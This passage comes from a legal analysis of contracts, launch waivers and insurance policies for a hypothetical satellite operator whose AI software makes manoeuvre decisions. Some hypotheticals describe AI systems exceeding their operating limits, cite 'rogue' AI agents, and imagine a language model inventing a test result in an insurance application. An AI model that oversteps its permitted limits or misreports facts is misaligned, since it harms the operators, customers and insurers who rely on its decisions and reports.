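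The schedule delegates "no-go" to the AI and reserves "go" for a person. Tarnside would pay a delay fee for a mistaken "no-go" but could lose the satellites after a mistaken "go". A launch company carrying satellites for 50 customers would probably refuse this wording, because one customer's manager being asleep could delay the launch for everyone. Tarnside would then have to finish its checks before handing over the satellites. Whatever the customer reports, a US launch company still needs its own mission director's approval.

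### Skill, care and gross negligence

The contract requires Tarnside to run its satellites "with reasonable skill and care". This leaves the same gap as the fault standard in the Liability Convention, because carefully tested software can still make a manoeuvre that no competent controller would have made.

The law of negligence may not settle this for AI agents. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies will have to show reasonable protective measures as incidents caused by such agents come to look foreseeable. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care can't remove the risk. If it can't, a customer could lose a lot to a careful supplier and recover nothing. The parties can avoid the argument by deciding in advance who pays:

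> Tarnside shall use reasonable skill and care in choosing, testing, limiting and supervising its software. Tarnside also breaches this clause if the software makes a decision that a competent flight controller with the same data would not have made. Tarnside bears any loss from a decision outside the operating limits, whatever care it took.

Tarnside's lawyers will probably resist the last sentence, but the sentence is reasonable because Tarnside sets the limits and runs the checker that enforces them.

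In many space contracts each side also waives its claims against the other, unless the loss came from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Software cannot act wilfully, so the waiver might never lapse, however badly Tarnside ran the system. The waiver could also lapse too easily. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A jury that did so could find gross negligence in an ordinary malfunction.

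The Singapore court's method gives a better test. The question becomes what people at Tarnside knew while they let the software run, and the contract can list the facts that count:

> The waiver does not cover loss from a software decision if, at the time of the decision, the accountable person
> - had received a report that the software was exceeding its limits, and had not suspended it;
> - had allowed anyone to switch off the independent checker; or
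> - had allowed the software to run without the tests in the decision schedule.
>
> An unexpected decision is not, by itself, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

"Had received a report" is deliberate. If the clause said "knew", the head of operations would be safer leaving her messages unread.

### The waivers that US launch licences require

Tarnside can negotiate most waivers, but not the one required for a US launch. Section 440.17 of the FAA's rules requires the licensed launch company to exchange waivers with its customers and contractors, who must pass the same terms down to their own contractors. Each party bears its own property damage and any injury to its own employees, and gives up its claims against the others, regardless of fault. The rule is meant to keep a failed launch from producing dozens of lawsuits among companies that all knew the risk. People outside the launch aren't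 bound by these waivers.

Suppose the launch company's software wrongly ends a flight and destroys ten Tarnside satellites worth 20 million dollars. Tarnside can't recover the loss from the launch company, even if the company tested the software carelessly. Tarnside probably can't sue the firm that wrote the software either, because the FAA counts suppliers of goods and services as contractors.

The FAA's standard agreement makes an exception for wilful misconduct but not for gross negligence. The misconduct must be by a party, a contractor, or their directors, officers, employees or agents. A court that followed the Perplexity ruling would presumably read "agents" as people and companies, so Tarnside would have to find someone who meant to do wrong or knowingly let it happen. The parties have little room to change these terms because the launch licence depends on them. Tarnside's own launch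 contract should define wilful misconduct the same way as the FAA's agreement. Otherwise, the conduct behind an explosion could count as wilful misconduct under one document but not the other.

The waiver covers only the licensed launch or re-entry. It doesn't protect Tarnside if its software causes a collision in orbit a year later, so Tarnside needs separate terms with its neighbours.

### NASA's promise to hold still

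Under a March 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, either autonomously or on command from SpaceX. NASA agreed not to manoeuvre during a possible conjunction unless SpaceX tells it otherwise, so that the two spacecraft don't move into each other's path.

The agreement gives the duty to a company, so it works the same way whether software or an engineer chooses the manoeuvre. It also doesn't require anyone to negotiate at night. NASA's commitment is unusual because it has promised to do nothing even when its own spacecraft may be in danger.

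Its weak point is silence. If Starlink's system fails without SpaceX noticing, NASA hears nothing and holds still as it promised. The 22 avoidance failures that SpaceX reported work out at about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres, and NASA can largely prevent the most common cause, a poor prediction of the other object's path, by sharing its own. A smaller operator with less tested software should offer its neighbour a positive signal:

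> Once Tarnside has claimed a conjunction, Pellworth shall hold its course until the satellites have passed, unless Tarnside withdraws the claim. Tarnside's software shall confirm when its satellite has stored the manoeuvre command. If no confirmation arrives by the time in the decision schedule, Pellworth's system shall alert its duty officer, who may then manoeuvre after telephoning Tarnside. Pellworth is not at fault for holding its course under this clause.

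The last sentence protects Pellworth in a dispute between the companies, but it wouldn't bind their governments if one made a claim under the Liability Convention.

### AI suppliers' terms, and who bears the loss

If Tarnside buys its software from an AI company, that company's terms also apply. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic left the customer to judge whether an output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it first. Both companies generally limited their liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in several areas, including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

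These terms change often and large customers negotiate their own, so Tarnside has to read the version it signed. Two conflicts are likely. A review requirement could forbid a decision that the regulator has agreed to delegate, and Tarnside would breach the supplier's terms each time the AI made that decision alone. And if the supplier updates a model without warning, Tarnside can't give its regulator 15 days' notice of software that decides differently. The purchase contract should fix the model version and list the delegated decisions as permitted uses. Part of the IISL working group's report covers model clauses for buying AI systems, which could serve as a starting point.

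The UN model law leaves the relationship between a system's user and its supplier alone, so a claim against the supplier depends on their contract and on general law. With the clauses above, the losses would fall roughly like this:

| Event | Who bears the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnside's software offers the mapping firm too large a credit, within the limits the firm has seen | Tarnside | The schedule delegated the decision, and the firm had no reason to doubt it |
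| A careful avoidance manoeuvre loses images | Tarnside up to the agreed credit, and the mapping firm beyond it | The contract fixes the rate |
| The launch company's software destroys Tarnside's satellites | Tarnside | The launch waiver applies regardless of fault |
| A bought AI agent makes a bad manoeuvre and destroys Pellworth's satellite | Tarnside, less what it can recover from the supplier | Tarnside used the software, and the supplier's liability has a cap |

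The term in the last row could cost Tarnside the most. If Tarnside pays its supplier 150,000 dollars a year and a collision destroys satellites worth 42 million, the cap would cover about 0.4 per cent of the loss. Even in a year without a collision, the earlier estimate of 350,000 dollars in expected losses from bad manoeuvres is more than twice the most the supplier would have to pay. A supplier has little reason to raise the cap for a customer of Tarnside's size, although it might accept a higher one for failures it can prevent, such as an unannounced change of model.

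## Rewriting insurance policies that rely on human conduct

Tarnside's software supplier will pay at most 150,000 dollars for a bad decision, so Tarnside depends on its insurers for the rest of a large loss. Tarnside's in-orbit policy excludes any loss that its staff caused "knowingly or recklessly". Other space policies contain similar terms about what people knew, intended or did, and each is open to dispute when software made the decision.

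### What space insurance covers, and who buys it

Insurers divide a satellite's life into stages. Morgan Lewis' *Satellite and Spacecraft Insurance* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes pre-launch cover for transport and ground testing, launch cover from ignition to the first tests in orbit, and in-orbit cover for the satellite's working life. The most common policy runs from launch to the end of the first year, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2019). In-orbit cover can also pay for a constructive total loss, when a satellite still responds but has lost too much capacity to be worth running.

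Licence rules on insurance deal mainly with third-party cover. According to Clyde & Co's *Launching Liability* (2025), the United States requires this cover for a launch or re-entry licence but, unlike Britain, does not require it for operating in orbit. Insuring the satellite itself is usually a commercial choice.

Most operators in low orbit choose not to insure their satellites. SpaceX, for example, bears Starlink's risk itself. Clyde & Co cites a report that about 300 of the roughly 10,000 satellites in orbit are insured. AXA XL (2022), an insurer, counted 47 insured satellites in low orbit, out of about 4,400 in a group that also included some other orbits. Large communications satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, often cost more than 200 million dollars each, and lenders insist that the owners insure them, according to Reed Smith, a law firm.

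In 2005 New Skies Satellites, a Dutch operator, paid a yearly premium of 2.75 per cent of the sum insured for one of its large satellites. At that rate, Tarnside would pay 11 million dollars a year to insure its 400-million-dollar fleet, the price of five and a half satellites. Current rates for small satellites may be very different, but a company that rarely loses more than one or two a year would do better to keep spares than to buy insurance. The argument for spares is weaker when software is involved, because one fault could destroy many satellites in the same week.

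An older FAA report lists another option, constellation insurance, which covers the service a low-orbit fleet provides rather than the individual satellites. It would suit Tarnside if the mapping firm's payments matter more than the hardware.

The space insurance market is small, with yearly premiums of about $550 to $600 million, according to *Understanding and mitigating the impacts of space-related risks* (2025), a paper by the CRO Forum, a group of insurers' risk officers. The loss of two imaging satellites on a Vega-C rocket in 2022 led to a claim of about $200 million, about a third of a year's premiums.

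Tarnside is negotiating at a good time. Gallagher's *Space market update Q4 2025* (2026) put insurers' net profit for 2025 at about $500 million, after heavy losses in the previous two years. By July 2026, competition had made some insurers more willing to accept new technology, according to Gallagher's *Space Insurance Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). Gallagher is a broker and gains when companies buy cover, but it also reports that insurers remain very cautious about small satellites like Tarnside's, because few operators insure them beyond launch and insurers therefore can't spread the risk.

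### When software destroys a satellite on purpose

Satellite insurance policies are usually confidential, but two are on file with the US securities regulator. The New Skies policy covered three satellites from November 2005, and ICO Global Communications' *Satellite Launch and In-Orbit Insurance Policy* covered the launch and first year of one satellite from 2008. Both concern geostationary satellites, and newer wordings may differ. Both pay for a loss from almost any cause, including software errors, unless an exclusion or a condition prevents it, so the difficulty lies in the exclusions and conditions.

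Suppose Tarnside installs an update that misreads battery data and makes ten healthy satellites appear to be failing. On the first evening of a holiday weekend, the software requests approval to retire them, but the person on call has a broken phone. After a day without an answer, the software follows the fallback in the decision schedule and starts the descent. When staff return, the satellites have too little fuel left to climb back, and the loss is 20 million dollars. The descent was deliberate, but it was based on a wrong diagnosis.

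ICO's policy excludes wilful or intentional acts of the insured company "designed to cause loss or failure of the Satellite". Whether this exclusion covers the descent depends on whose intention counts. If the software is only a tool, a person must have intended the loss, and nobody at Tarnside meant to lose a healthy satellite. If the software's acts count as Tarnside's own, then Tarnside deliberately brought down ten satellites.

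The same problem would arise if a human controller made this mistake, since she too would have meant to bring the satellites down. The exclusion doesn't apply to employees or contractors who act outside their authority, presumably so that sabotage by an angry employee stays insured. Read literally, the exclusion could bar a claim when an employee follows mistaken orders but not when she breaks the rules. Software that exceeded its limits would resemble the saboteur, but it is neither an employee nor a contractor, so the exception might not cover it.

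Tarnside would probably win this argument. New York law governs both policies, and New York courts tend to read unclear exclusions against the insurer, although less readily when a broker negotiated the wording for the policyholder. The exclusion in ICO's policy makes an exception for the range safety officer, the official who may destroy a rocket to protect the public. ICO's insurers had therefore agreed to pay for some deliberate destruction as long as the person responsible was doing their job. An insurer could extend the same exception to software that acts within a decision schedule.

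Hijacking exclusions need checking too. ICO's applies only to people with political or terrorist motives. New Skies' applies to any "wrongful exercise of control" without the company's consent, and doesn't specify that a person must exercise it. If Tarnside's software exceeded its limits, an insurer could argue that this was wrongful control. The argument is weak because the clause is clearly about hijackers, but adding "by a person" would rule it out.

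### What people knew, and whether they were careful

New Skies had to report a loss within 30 days of the day its chief financial officer or chief technical officer "has been notified" of it. An automatic email might count as notice even if neither officer had opened it. Capable software is more likely to leave the officers uninformed, since it could work around a failing part for months without alerting anyone. New Skies also had to file its full claim within 210 days of the end of cover, whatever its officers knew, so a company that learned of the failure too late could lose a valid claim.

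**Reporting a change.** New Skies had to tell its insurers promptly when it became "aware" of a material change in the information it had given them, or of a fault likely to increase the risk. If it didn't, the insurers would not pay for any loss that resulted directly from that failure. Tarnside's managers know they are moving manoeuvres from staff to software, so they would have to report the change if their original application described controllers approving each command. It is less clear whether Tarnside is "aware" of a fault that only its software has detected. ICO's duty to report changes ended at launch, so a company with that wording could automate its control room after launch and would have to tell its insurers only if they asked.

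Both policies allow the insurers to refuse all cover if the company knowingly misrepresents an important fact. If Tarnside used a language model to complete its application and the model invented a test result, nobody would have knowingly misrepresented it. But the insurers also state that they relied on the information being true, which gives them another argument for refusing cover. A named person should check the application against the test records.

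Due diligence required both companies to take reasonable steps to avoid losses and to act "as if uninsured". This duty works fairly well without a human decision-maker because it falls on the company and covers how it chooses and supervises software. It can also cover the software's settings. Suppose Tarnside's software weighs the fuel a manoeuvre would use against the satellite's value. If an engineer set that value at the 200,000 dollars Tarnside would lose after an insurance payment, rather than the full 2 million, the software would take more risks at the insurer's expense.

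Whether used fuel counts as a loss can depend on why it was used. In ICO's policy, fuel that the company deliberately uses to move the satellite away from its assigned position doesn't count towards a shortened life, unless the move was meant to avoid or reduce an insured loss. If software emptied a tank to avoid debris that wasn't there, the claim could depend on whether the software's purpose was enough to meet this exception. The best evidence would be the software's record of the collision risk it calculated.

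### Third-party cover

Third-party policies depend less on human conduct. *Satellite In-Orbit Third Party Liability Insurance Wording*, from the Indian insurer Tata AIG, covers the company and its employees, agents and consultants while they do their jobs. "Agent" means a person or a firm, so an AI agent isn't insured, but that hardly matters because Tarnside would be the one paying. The policy also covers liability under the Liability Convention and lets the Indian government settle such a claim after consulting the insurer, which could avoid a dispute over whether software can be at fault.

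The event must cause damage "unexpectedly". Tarnside's schedule accepts a remaining risk of up to 1 in 100,000 after each manoeuvre. If all 8,400 manoeuvres a year left that much risk, the yearly chance of a collision would be about 8 per cent. Knowing that chance isn't the same as expecting a particular satellite to be hit, and insurers routinely price known chances, though an insurer might still argue that these figures make a collision expected.

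The exclusion for malicious acts wouldn't apply to an unintentional software error. It could apply if somebody hacked the software. Morgan Lewis describes separate cyber insurance that pays for regaining control of a hijacked satellite and for lost revenue.

Tata AIG treats all damage from exposure to "the same general conditions" as one event. If one software flaw caused three collisions, an insurer using this wording could argue that they were a single event and pay the policy limit only once. Tarnside should ask for a separate limit for each collision, or buy a limit large enough for several.

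### Pilots, masters and crews

Many policies for light aircraft contain a pilot warranty, which restricts cover to flights by named pilots or by pilots with a stated licence and number of flying hours. If software flies the aircraft, nobody meets the condition, and the insurer may refuse a claim even if lightning caused the crash. The FAA's proposed drone rules include no remote pilot role, so such a clause could exclude every flight made under them. Insurers require flying hours as evidence of skill, so a rewritten policy can replace a 500-hour minimum with a test record for a stated version of the software.

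If Tarnside's insurance application states that "trained controllers approve every manoeuvre" and the insurer relies on that statement, it works much like a pilot warranty, even if Tarnside did not intend to give one.

Ship insurance has the opposite weakness. The Institute Time Clauses, a London standard wording for hulls dating from 1983, cover only damage from listed causes. One is "negligence of Master Officers Crew or Pilots", where "pilots" are local experts who guide ships into port. If an engineer forgets to open an oil valve and ruins the engine, the clause covers the damage, provided that the owner or manager wasn't careless too. If software leaves the valve shut, no one on the list has been negligent, and the owner has to find another listed cause, such as a hidden defect in the machinery.

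The gap is mainly in cover for damage that software does to the ship's own equipment. The same wording covers perils of the sea, which include most accidental collisions and groundings, whoever or whatever was steering, and a master who works ashore under the new ship code still counts as a master. Adding "or error of any system performing their duties" would close the gap. Space policies that pay for any cause not excluded don't need this addition.

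### The insurer that pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires insurers to compensate victims when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. Victims don't have to prove that anybody was negligent. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act covers injury and damage to other property but not damage to the car itself.

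Human conduct still matters to some extent under the Act. An insurer may exclude or limit its liability to an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. If somebody else was hurt, the insurer must still pay them, but can then recover the money from that insured person. The Act applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving, so insurers have little experience of such claims.

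Space insurers would find the second step harder. An insurer that has paid a claim takes over the policyholder's rights against others, so the liability cap in the software supplier's terms would apply to the insurer too. ICO's insurers also gave up claims against its suppliers where ICO had already promised that they would. An insurer that pays first for a loss in orbit may therefore bear the whole loss, and it will charge a higher premium for that risk. Tarnside could lower the premium by negotiating a higher cap with its supplier.

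### AI exclusions and explicit AI cover

Until recently, most commercial policies did not mention AI and so covered it by default. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick, reports that insurers are now adding exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion that removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

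This exclusion should have little direct effect on collisions in orbit because, as Morgan Lewis points out, standard property and liability policies typically already exclude losses outside the atmosphere. It could matter on the ground, for example if a language model at Tarnside gave a maintenance crew the wrong instructions for an antenna.

The exclusions in management policies are broader. Fenwick reports that several insurers have introduced "absolute" exclusions for claims arising from any use of AI. Some are in directors' and officers' policies, which pay when investors or regulators pursue a company's managers. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted one in 2025. That year AIG and Great American asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Tarnside's head of operations should read the company's directors' and officers'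 policy before she agrees to be the accountable person. If she is an officer of the company and investors sue her for letting software move the satellites, an absolute exclusion could leave her to pay for her own defence.

Other insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla, a start-up, began offering liability cover backed by Lloyd's insurers in 2025. Such policies can pay when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Fenwick says explicit AI cover is at an early stage and not yet widely adopted, and warns that a policy listing the AI risks it covers may leave out others.

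It isn't clear whether any space insurer has adopted an AI exclusion or sells explicit AI cover. Gallagher's two market updates of 2026 mention neither, but they are short summaries of prices and claims, so this is only weak evidence that neither exists. Publicly filed policies may not settle the question either, because companies can redact them. ICO blacked out the last of the 12 exclusions in its policy before filing it.

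Space insurers have an older model for excluding a technology. Tata AIG's wording still includes two clauses from 2001 about computers failing when the year changed. The first excludes any liability caused by such a failure. The second restores cover for injury or physical damage if the failure causes a spacecraft accident, and requires the insured company to disclose in writing what it knows about the problem. If Tarnside's insurer insists on an AI exclusion, the company should ask for the same arrangement, which would keep cover for collisions but not for disputes over bad data or missed images.

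### Wording that follows the decision schedule

Tarnside could propose these clauses for both policies, with illustrative periods:

> 1. The insurer has read the attached decision schedule and accepts that software makes the decisions marked "delegated" without a person's approval.
> 2. The insurer shall pay for a loss that the software caused, including one that it chose to cause, unless the accountable person
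>    - knew that the decision was wrong and let it stand;
>    - had allowed anyone to switch off the independent checker; or
>    - had received a report that the software was exceeding its limits or using faulty data, and had not suspended it within 24 hours.
> 3. If the software acted outside its operating limits, the deductible doubles.
> 4. Tarnside shall send the insurer every notice of new software that it sends the regulator. The insurer accepts the change unless it objects within ten days. Cover continues after an urgent fix while the insurer considers it.
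> 5. The time for reporting a loss starts when the software alerts the accountable person or the deputy. Late notice reduces a payment only by what the delay cost the insurer.
> 6. Tarnside shall set the software to value its satellites as if they were uninsured.
> 7. The insurer shall pay an injured third party even if clause 2 would exclude the loss, up to the sum that the licence requires Tarnside to insure. It may then recover the payment from Tarnside.

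Covering only decisions within the operating limits, as an insurer might prefer, would repeat the mistake of the pilot warranty. Software that breaks its limits has malfunctioned, and malfunctions are the main thing Tarnside wants to insure. Clause 3 gives Tarnside a reason to keep the limits working without removing the cover.

Clause 2 depends on nearly the same facts that end the waiver in Tarnside's contracts. One inquiry could therefore settle both questions, but Tarnside would lose its insurance in the same cases in which its customers could sue it. Clause 7 protects outsiders from that loss of insurance. The insurer takes the risk that Tarnside can't repay it, which is easier to accept when the insured company has a 400-million-dollar fleet than when it is a start-up with two satellites.

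The ten days in clause 4 come from ICO's policy, whose insurers accepted a change if they didn't respond in that time. That period fits within the 15 days' notice that Tarnside gives its regulator. If the insurer objects, Tarnside can keep the old version or run the new one without cover for its effects.

Getting insurers to agree may take months. ICO's policy listed 26 insurers, and any change needed the written agreement of the company and its insurers. Tarnside should start seeking agreement well before its licence changes. Otherwise the regulator could allow the software to work alone before the insurers have accepted it.

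### Tarnside's claims under each policy

Suppose Tarnside claims for the ten satellites that its software retired by mistake, and the deductible is 2 million dollars. In a separate accident, its software causes a collision with Pellworth's weather satellite, and Tarnside is liable for 40 million dollars.

| Policy | Ten satellites retired by mistake | Collision with Pellworth's satellite |
|---|---|---|
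| Unchanged | 18 million or nothing, depending on whether staff were reckless | Probably 40 million |
| Absolute AI exclusion | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| AI exclusion that restores cover for accidents | Probably nothing | 40 million |
| Rewritten | 18 million | 40 million |

Under the unchanged in-orbit policy, the insurer would argue that somebody was reckless, perhaps the manager who let the software retire ten satellites after one unanswered request. If Tarnside has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the claim has an expected value of about 10.8 million dollars before legal costs, and the company may wait years for the money.

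The absolute exclusion could start a different dispute. The software began the descent because people had written a rule that it should do so after a day without an answer, so Tarnside could argue that a fixed rule, rather than AI, destroyed the satellites. The insurer would reply that an AI system had judged the batteries to be failing, and a clause excluding any loss "arising out of" the use of AI is probably wide enough to include that. The collision would be more serious for Tarnside, which would owe 40 million dollars, a tenth of the value of its fleet. If its licence requires third-party cover, the exclusion might also put it in breach of the licence.

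Under the rewritten policy, the insurer pays for the ten satellites because the software followed the schedule and the accountable person had no warning. Tarnside would bear the whole 20 million if an engineer had reported the strange battery readings to the head of operations on Thursday morning and she had left the software running until the descent began on Saturday, because she would have had more than 24 hours to suspend it.

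The insurer will want a higher premium for this certainty. If it expected such a loss once in 50 years, the extra cover would be worth about 360,000 dollars a year, roughly 3 per cent of an 11-million-dollar premium. Nobody has the records to check that estimate of once in 50 years. Tarnside could offer its logs and the results of its planted-error tests, from which an insurer would learn more than from the number of controllers on its payroll.
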